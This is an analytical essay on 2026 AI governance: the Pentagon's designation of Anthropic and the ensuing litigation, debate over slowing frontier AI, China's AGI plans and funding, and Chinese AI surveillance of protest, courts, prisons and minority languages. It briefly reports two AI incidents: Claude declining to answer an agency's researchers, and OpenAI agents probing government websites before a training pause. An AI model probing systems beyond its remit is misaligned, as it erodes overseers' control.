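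The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because labelling Anthropic a risk implies that it endangers national security, while compelling it to provide Claude implies that it is essential.

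Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

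The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the government's own business. Its agreement with the government was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government has little hold over a laboratory through its own purchases and much more through contractors that are also the laboratory's customers.

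As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objects to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements and bargaining position.

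Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of the talks, argued that Anthropic had sought a veto over military operations and could no longer be trusted with the design of its models. According to Michael, the company's negotiators had said that commanders would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

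That concern is reasonable, since a contractual limit could come to light in the middle of a battle. It justifies buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon was always free to do, but not requiring a company with an unrelated defence contract to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government's own behaviour also weakens the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day the company received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

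### Where the law stands

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misapplied a statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary".

The appeals court in Washington sided with the government. In April it refused to pause the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, MeriTalk reports. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026),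 and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. The judges accepted accounts of two incidents, one in which Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic said that a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

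The difference in wording explains only part of the conflict. The courts also disagree about why the government acted, which is a question of fact. Lin concluded that Hegseth was punishing public criticism, while the appeals court attributed the government's actions to the failed negotiations and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. Lin's reading fits the timing and language of the announcements better. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the government announced the penalties on social media a day after Amodei's statement, before anyone had written a risk assessment.

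For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, while the second remains in force for Pentagon contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat the second designation as binding. According to Mondaq, they need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

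On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

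The dispute was over what the government may do with models that already exist. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove two restrictions on Claude, and nobody in the record proposed using it to speed up general AI. The threat doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, since it may simply have wanted no supplier to set limits. But the dispute does show that a government with the world's largest chip supply within its borders will fight hard over applied uses of AI, which one wouldn't expect from the simple version of the abundance account. Competition between laboratories also served the government better than compulsion, since it never got Anthropic's agreement but had a willing replacement the same day.

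### The argument over pace

By September 2026 some of the companies wanted to go more slowly than the government did. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

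Trump refused. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press, and said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews. Three days earlier, China's foreign ministry had said that it "attaches importance" to "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

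The companies' calls may be partly self-interested, since a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading firms. But at least one of them has delayed its own work out of caution. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after its agents had probed government websites. Laboratories also have a legitimate reason to want the state involved, since antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a pace.

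Trump's refusal is weaker evidence that the government wants general AI than it looks, because it required no money or chips from him. Rivalry with China would be enough to explain it, and so would the dislike of regulation he has shown since January 2025. The accord he signed on the day of his vow also fits these explanations, because it lets the companies build as fast as they choose and leaves the checking to auditors they hire. If the laboratories did slow down, the government would have to decide whether to fund the race itself, which private spending has so far made unnecessary.

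## China: what its plans say about general AI

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 calls for exploring paths to general AI. This takes up half a sentence in about 140 pages, and most of the plan's other passages on AI concern chips, computing power, factories, hospitals and schools. Analysts disagree about whether the half-sentence shows that general AI is a national goal or only that China wants to keep the option of pursuing it.

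### The texts, from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. *Full Translation* (2017), by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, calls the plan "seminal". The plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also listed a topic for theoretical research that sounds like AGI, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in Johnson's (2025) translation, but the phrase doesn't describe a system to build. In an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, the sceptic says that Beijing spent only about $300 million on its national AI "megaproject" and divided the money among dozens of small research projects.

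In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, China's top leaders had not used the term "artificial general intelligence" before.

Two years later their emphasis had shifted to application. On 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI since 2018, Xi Jinping told his colleagues to "give prominence to application" (translated from the text in United Daily News). He also invoked the "new whole-nation system", under which the state concentrates resources on a priority, as it would in a crash programme. But he applied the phrase to advanced chips and basic software, and the published text does not mention general AI. Four days later he visited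 a Shanghai incubator for companies that build large models, so the emphasis on application did not mean he had lost interest in the models themselves.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", an initiative to spread the use of AI. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs on Chinese industrial policy, notes that the document never mentions competition or the United States. The opinions set targets for the "deep integration" of AI into six key areas, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Deep integration cannot be measured to the nearest ten percentage points, but officials now have to report progress on adoption. In January 2026 a follow-up scheme for manufacturing added a target of 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.

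China's national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In Euclera's EU-funded translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan encourages innovation in agents, robots and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), gives the Chinese sentence, which has no word for "actively", so the English is slightly stronger than the original.

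The plan contains a second reference to general AI that commentators have mostly missed. Its list of brain science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Its list of AI projects covers chips, software, model design, algorithms, and data governance and security, but does not mention general AI. This suggests that if Beijing has a favoured route to general AI, it may involve neuroscience as well as larger language models.

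The planners call only for exploring general AI, but they use much stronger language for other aims. They want the country to "fully implement" AI Plus and to take "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and a handful of other technologies. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention general AI.

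*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan used the same Chinese term, so the claim is wrong if that term is what counts. The sentence is probably the first such reference in a Five-Year Plan, which matters. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that these plans set the country's top-level focus and that officials' promotion criteria usually follow from them.

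General AI has moved from a research topic in a specialist plan to a direction in the national plan. Meanwhile, applied AI went from one of many priorities to having its own chapter. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another DigiChina contributor, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in its 2021 predecessor. Almost all of the 52 are about something other than AGI.

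### Whether the Chinese term means AGI

The Chinese term for general AI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two can mean "general" or "general-purpose". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators choose between "artificial general intelligence" and other translations depending on context. Costigan prefers "general-purpose". In her reading, the term describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind.

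Party media have supported her reading. A couple of months after the Politburo's statement of April 2023, an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the difference between specialised AI and 通用人工智能. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the article described systems that can do several kinds of task and placed the technology in its "early stages". Officials often learn from such articles how to interpret a leader's phrase, so the articles are better evidence of its meaning than a dictionary is.

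Judging by the wording of the 2026 plan, however, general AI most likely means a more capable kind of AI than today's. The planners ask researchers to explore paths to general AI, and in the next sentence they promote "general-purpose large language models", which already exist, alongside models for particular industries. If the two terms meant the same thing, the planners would be asking researchers to explore paths to something that already exists.

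That still falls well short of what people in California often mean by AGI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an equivalent of AGI within 12 to 24 months, according to Costigan. The Chinese plan sets no human-level threshold, gives no date, and doesn't suggest that the first country to succeed would gain a permanent lead.

Chinese speakers can be more explicit when they want to be. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", and called it a commanding height in great-power competition. Strong AI is a more definite idea than 通用人工智能, so at least one person close to the leadership had it in mind. Gao heads Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-designated research institute in Shenzhen, and has an obvious interest in the government sharing his view.

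### The case that Beijing is not racing

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes other industries more productive, and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". RAND reached a similar view in 2025. It listed Beijing's economic goals for 2030 as an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. A government with those goals would judge its AI policy by factory output, regardless of who had the best model.

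The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race between the United States and China "powerful, yet misleading". AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* (2025) adds an argument from Beijing's behaviour, starting with a question Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised at a think-tank event. Krejsa suggested that if Xi believed what some American laboratories predict about AI, he should find even a slight American lead nearly intolerable, and asked why the competition had not been more destabilising. One answer is that Xi doesn't believe those predictions. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips also fit that answer.

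China's regulators also seem to have been in no hurry. Baidu, the search company, had a demo version of its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it publicly. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

Neither example is strong evidence. Ding may have been reassuring foreigners, as ChinaTalk's believer suggests. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, points out that Chinese licensing rules apply to products for the public. A laboratory can train any model for internal use, so China could regulate chatbots strictly and still make a serious effort on general AI.

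### The case that it is, or may be

Johnson gives the fullest argument on the other side in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that Beijing is combining diffusion and AGI into a single state-directed project rather than choosing between them. He treats the 2017 phrase as a sign that the party's idea of the "frontier" has always included general AI.

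Much of this is plausible, since factories and hospitals that use AI produce the data and revenue that better models depend on. But a research topic from 2017 is weak evidence of a "critical objective". The idea of fusion also makes the claim hard to test, because if a robot in a car plant counts as a step towards AGI, any Chinese spending on AI would confirm it.

Recorded Future is even more emphatic, assessing that leadership in the race to AGI is "almost certainly perceived" in both China and the United States as critical to national security. Its evidence on funding, regulation, talent, chips, adoption and model performance is relevant to whether China could win, but much less to what its leaders want. The company also expects diffusion to decide which country gains most from AI, and compares American fears about Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when poor information led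 Washington to overestimate Soviet strength.

State-backed research offers better evidence. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) surveys Chinese work on general AI and sets out five theoretical paths to it. *Wuhan's AI Development*, also from Georgetown University's CSET, describes one of these efforts, in which researchers in Wuhan expose AI systems to real-world problems as part of what it calls "China's march to general AI". Supporters of this approach, known as embodied AI, often doubt that larger language models will ever lead to AGI. They expect more from machines that learn by acting in the physical world.

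This is a good answer to sceptics who look only for giant data centres, because a state that prefers a different route would build fewer of them and might still be serious about the goal. But it doesn't show that China considers the goal urgent. Governments pay for research on many distant possibilities, and the Five-Year Plan gives nuclear fusion and quantum computers the same kind of support.

The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is named after its goal. At the end of October, People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) described an episode of a People's Daily programme, with the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, as host. He presented an assistant that answers residents' requests in Chongqing, a model that adjusts the equipment in an asphalt factory, and a weather-warning system used in more than 50 countries. The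 programme was about AI Plus, so his examples are weak evidence of what his institute researches, but they do show how the party likes to present AI to its own public, even when the presenter has spent his career on general intelligence.

### The laboratories' aims

The heads of several Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build general AI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, talks of research on superintelligence. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has described AGI as his company's "ultimate goal", and his idea of it is very close to the Californian one. He defined it as AI able to do more than 80% of what people can do, and gave the commercial reason for pursuing it, that wages make up half of the world's economic output.

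Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has backed away from building its own foundation models.

The ambitious companies have also had much less money than their American rivals. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI equipment over three years. That is $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google spent in 2024. ChinaTalk's sceptic compares Alibaba's and Tencent's $341 million investment in Zhipu with the $14 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI.

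It is unclear whether the state shares these aims. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, and those who think the state does share them take this as official endorsement. Sceptics reply that makers of hardware and cars, such as Huawei and BYD, had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. If Liang asked Li to support AGI, he had little success. The work report they supposedly discussed promised wider use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers.

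Costigan sees this as a settled arrangement in which officials let founders talk about AGI but signal to companies, investors and the media that it must not become China's only approach. According to Charles Sun of Yale, another DigiChina contributor, the state sends these signals by making the choices it prefers cheaper, rather than by ordering companies to build particular models, and companies adjust before anyone requires them to. Zhipu, for instance, adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public-sector customers had come to expect it. A company can pursue AGI for its own reasons under this system, as long as it also sells something the state wants.

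### Large clusters

A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably gather its chips in a few places. In early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic, nobody in China was building a cluster of 100,000 chips, though American companies were. The believer blamed export controls. The sceptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had spread them among small data centres, many of them half idle. On this view, China lacked an investor who believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together. But many of those chips were slow or hard to link, so a million of them may have made only a few good clusters.

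The industry ministry's programme supports the sceptical view. When the ministry included general AI in a funding round after the Politburo's 2023 statement, the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025. The ministry also grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

Plans have grown since then. The state-owned site planned in Xinjiang would have had nearly 100,000 chips, and Zhipu has used that many Chinese-made chips to run a model, though not to train it. CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs* reported in March 2026 that the government had promised to build "hyper-scale" clusters. The Five-Year Plan's own wording is more cautious, calling for "feasibility studies". The plan also calls for lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies, which would spread computing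 power more widely.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, but said it would change its view if the government or big investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone. The half-sentence in the plan is a slight change in tone. The plan also brings some centralisation by extending a national network for pooling computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the network as an efficiency measure that sends work to underused data centres, and the plan's concern with waste and idle capacity fits her reading. If the feasibility studies lead to a cluster reserved for one laboratory, that would be much better evidence of a race than anything in the texts so far.

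### Where the money goes

The published totals for Chinese state support are large, but they mix different kinds of money.

| Programme | Announced size | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Third round of the "Big Fund" | $47 billion | Chips |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8.2 billion | AI companies in every part of the industry |
| Bank of China plan | at least $138 billion over five years | The whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials |
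| National venture guidance fund | about $138 billion, with a 20-year life | Young companies in AI, quantum technology, energy and other fields |

The Bank of China plan amounts to about $28 billion a year, which is what the four largest American technology companies together planned to spend every two weeks in 2026. Recorded Future warns that much of the plan's money may be existing investment under a new label. The guidance fund's size is a target, and the government hopes to raise part of the money from private investors.

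The state invests in companies mainly through guidance funds, which central, provincial and local governments set up with a mixture of public and private capital. A study cited by Recorded Future found that these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or almost $17 billion a year if nearly all of it dates from the last 11 of those years. The true figure for AI is probably lower, because the study identified AI companies by keywords in their business registrations, including "robotics" and "image processing". Recorded Future separately estimates, with low confidence, that central government research spending is several billion dollars a year, roughly the same as American civilian spending.

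Nobody can divide these sums exactly between chips, models and applications, because the largest programmes cover all three. Among the funds with a clear purpose, chips get the most money. The third round of the Big Fund, which invests in chips, is nearly six times the size of the national AI fund. Chan describes the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", a phrase that Americans more often use about AGI. But China could use the chips for cars, weapons and everyday AI as well as for general AI, so it isn't possible to tell from the chip spending which of these Beijing has in mind.

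Support for model developers comes largely through computing vouchers. Local governments issue these to companies that rent time in data centres, and they typically cover 30–60% of the cost. Shanghai offers 80% of training fees. Beijing's city government pays 40% if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign, so its subsidy also helps Chinese chipmakers. Some data centres with Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by as much as half.

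The vouchers are too small for frontier work. American Affairs values a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000 and the largest, in Hangzhou, at $1.1 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, the Hangzhou voucher would cover about a fifth of a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, but less than 0.2% of one the size of Grok 4's. The vouchers suit a start-up that wants to adapt an existing model for hospitals or banks.

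Local rewards favour applications more openly. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for releasing a model as open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Buyers of AI-powered phones, robots and wearable devices can claim national consumer subsidies in 2026. Provinces that have announced initiatives explicitly on "AGI", such as Anhui and Guangdong, mostly direct them towards health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

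In July 2025 Xi himself complained that local officials kept choosing the same few industries, including AI and computing power, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" This duplication is the opposite of a concentrated programme, and it means that even the large national totals buy less than they appear to. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach and is letting several develop at once. That fits the spending better than either side's stronger claims do, but American Affairs also sees new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously.

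### Xi's July speeches and the talks with Washington

Xi spoke about AI twice in July 2026. On 8 July he told the country's leading scientists that AI was flourishing because of theoretical breakthroughs in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics. United Daily News quotes him as adding that the situation "urges us on, and also presses us". This was more urgent than his 2025 call to apply AI, and the mention of neuroscience recalls the brain-inspired system in the Five-Year Plan. But the features of AI that he listed, such as cooperation between people and machines, suggest widespread use more than a contest to build one superior system.

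Later that month Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech he presented AI as a public good and again promoted open-source models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). He also introduced WAICO, a new international organisation for AI based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and is meant to help poorer countries with infrastructure and skills.

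A leader who thought that Chinese models were about to give China a decisive advantage would be unlikely to encourage companies to release them for free. But Beijing may be reconsidering. Press reports said that the government was considering limits on exports of the most advanced models, although Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's visitors that they felt no pressure to close theirs. Export limits would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets, whatever it has written about general AI in its plans.

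When American executives called in September for slower frontier AI development, China's foreign ministry criticised calls for restrictions. Business Standard reports that state-linked commentators described some of the American proposals as a move in the technology competition. These reactions are weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a country with fewer chips has good reason to oppose a freeze that would preserve its rival's lead, even if it only wants AI to improve its factories. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' five-year plan, published the same month, lists AI alongside quantum technology, fusion and brain-computer interfaces and does not single it out as the ultimate goal.

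On 24 September Xi told President Trump that their countries had "more reasons to cooperate" on AI and a responsibility to keep it under human control. The next day, according to Axios, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. In its statement, Beijing called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel doesn't commit either government to a pace of development, and Beijing could want one because it fears American AGI or only because it fears an accident.

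## Surveillance, policing and censorship at home

China's AI Plus initiative covers industry, public services and governance, which includes predictive policing and what officials call social management. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) consider governance the part of the initiative that matters most for human rights. *The party's AI*, their report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes what Chinese authorities adopted between 2023 and 2025. By then Chinese police had been buying face recognition for a decade. American agencies also use AI on people inside the country, most visibly in immigration enforcement, though US law gives those people more ways to object than Chinese law does.

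Neither a tender nor a trial proves that officers rely on a system every day, because the system may never be delivered or may not be used routinely after the trial.

### Unrest and face recognition

The best evidence on why Chinese police buy these tools comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It matches 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts, prefecture by prefecture. The episodes are protests, public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott, and come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The contracts come from a Finance Ministry database covering 2013 to 2019, and about 28,000 of them were between public security bodies and companies that make face recognition. In one of these, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang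 ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

Their basic model is:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, and the quarter effect removes changes common to the whole country. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. In raw counts, about 18 more episodes of unrest led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

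A booming city might have both more protests and more money for its police. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest driven by the weather. They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The most useful predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect on purchases was larger when they used weather-driven unrest, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather could also affect purchases by hurting local incomes or budgets, but controlling for both barely changed the result.

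Police seem to have intended to use the face recognition they bought. After unrest, they also ordered more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers, and desk staff made up a larger share of the recruits.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more face recognition, so a simple comparison would make the technology look like a cause of protest. The economists instead studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less where police had already bought a lot of the technology. A stock of purchases one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by more than half when police had bought cameras as well. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that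 well-run cities just have fewer protests.

This second result is weaker than the first. The baseline estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level with the full set of controls. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so a police force that buys more face recognition may also recruit more informers or pay off more protesters. Beraja and colleagues ruled out several rival explanations, including police hiring and officials' career incentives, but they had no data on informers. They also measure unrest through the news, so the numbers would look the same if better-equipped police were better at keeping protests out of the news. They reply that Chinese censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, and that the result is similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

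Later events suggest that the tools may be better at punishing protesters than at preventing large protests. In 2022, people in many cities joined the "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, despite almost a decade of purchases of these tools. According to Ryan and colleagues, police then traced demonstrators who had covered their faces and never met an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

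Police contracts also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues counted the software that each firm registered with the government before and after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years after the contract, the firm had produced about ten more products than otherwise expected, a rise of almost half, and about five of these were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. This is probably partly because police work gives a company income and huge amounts of video to train on, and the company can use what it learns in products for shops or offices.

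Part of this gain may come from the kind of firm that wins police work. Police contractors produced almost ten more products than firms whose first contract in a similarly tense place came from another public body. After adjusting for firm size and contract value, the gap shrinks to four and is no longer statistically significant, though it remains significant when the economists use weather to predict the unrest. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality. Still, the finding makes it harder to separate tools of control from the diffusion of AI, since a state that buys surveillance may also be subsidising software for shops. The economists do not claim that China's political stability or its AI industry depends mainly on this exchange.

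### Police, courts and prisons since 2023

Ryan and colleagues draw on tenders, state media, police announcements and company material. They warn that both officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and they did not check the claims in detail. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the work. Their examples are at very different stages.

| System | Main evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
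| "City Brain", Pudong district, Shanghai | Press reports and official plans | In use since 2018 |
| AI platform for Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong | Tender of 2023 | Purchase |
| DeepSeek in police data platforms | Police announcements, 2025 | Claimed use |
| 206 System for criminal cases, Shanghai | Two academics with inside access | Routine use |
| Assistant for judges, Shenzhen | The court's own description | Claimed use, civil and commercial cases |
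| Emotion-reading roll call, Panyu Prison | Published reports | Reported use |
| AI treatment platform for drug offenders | Official report on a five-month exercise | Trial |
| Monitoring platform for minority languages | A laboratory's website | In development |

Pudong's City Brain combines data on everything from emergency calls to rubbish collection across the district. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Individual towns run their own platforms beneath it. Zhangjiang's tender called for software that could spot illegal parking, street vendors and laundry drying in the street, and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Baidu won the contract. The tender shows how easily a government can add political surveillance to a system for managing parking, though not how well the crowd alarm works or whether police act on it.

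In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street with a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. One success chosen by the police does not show how many false matches they investigated. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One bureau, in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses of generative AI are still at an early stage.

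The most intrusive system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, is older than any of these models. It combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informers to give people risk scores, Fergus Ryan of ASPI explains in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, an interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. Police can then detain someone for a pattern of behaviour without suspecting a particular crime. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, but superiors told officers to follow the platform without question. More advanced AI might have reduced the errors, but the people detained would still have had no way to contest them.

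The best evidence from the courts concerns Shanghai's 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek. It has linked police, prosecutors and judges since 2019. Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that the system used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to inform decisions on arrest and bail. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

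Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, which they began training in 2023 on more than 200,000 legal documents. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and get approval. Officials present the model as an aid, but this rule makes it easier to agree with the model than to depart from it. China's Supreme People's Court says AI will never make rulings. In Shenzhen, however, a system already drafts judgments for judges to confirm, and the court plans to extend it from civil and commercial suits to all types of case.

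Claims about efficiency deserve more caution. Anhui province reported that its iFlyTek system cut prosecutors' case review time by 50–70%, but has not shown how it measured this. Faster review also doesn't help defendants whose cases need more time, and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

The evidence is weakest for prisons. Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023, a label that can cover anything from location tracking to drones. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a roll call that flags prisoners who look angry so that a psychologist can intervene. Scientists dispute whether software can read emotions from faces, so the system may mostly punish people for their expressions. Fujian's prison authority says it is using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their family background, communications and risk reports. Building these profiles would take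 very little computing power, and a profile could affect how guards treat a prisoner even if it is wrong.

### Languages that the market ignores

Most Chinese agencies can adapt a free model, but adapting one works badly for languages that companies have little reason to support. China's population of 1.4 billion includes about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and other commercial models handle these groups' languages too poorly for effective monitoring.

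The state has therefore paid for its own models. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. The laboratory's website describes a future "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to track topics and sentiment in text, pictures and video. In June 2025 the party committee and government of Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan models, citing development and "long-term stability". The technology does not yet seem to meet these aims, since companies were still advertising in 2025 for human censors who could read Tibetan and Uyghur.

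This is the clearest case of the Chinese state paying to develop a model partly for control, instead of waiting for someone else to build one. The model doesn't need to match those of the best American laboratories, because a system that classifies posts in Tibetan can be useful even if it is far behind the frontier in mathematics or programming.

### Censorship inside the models

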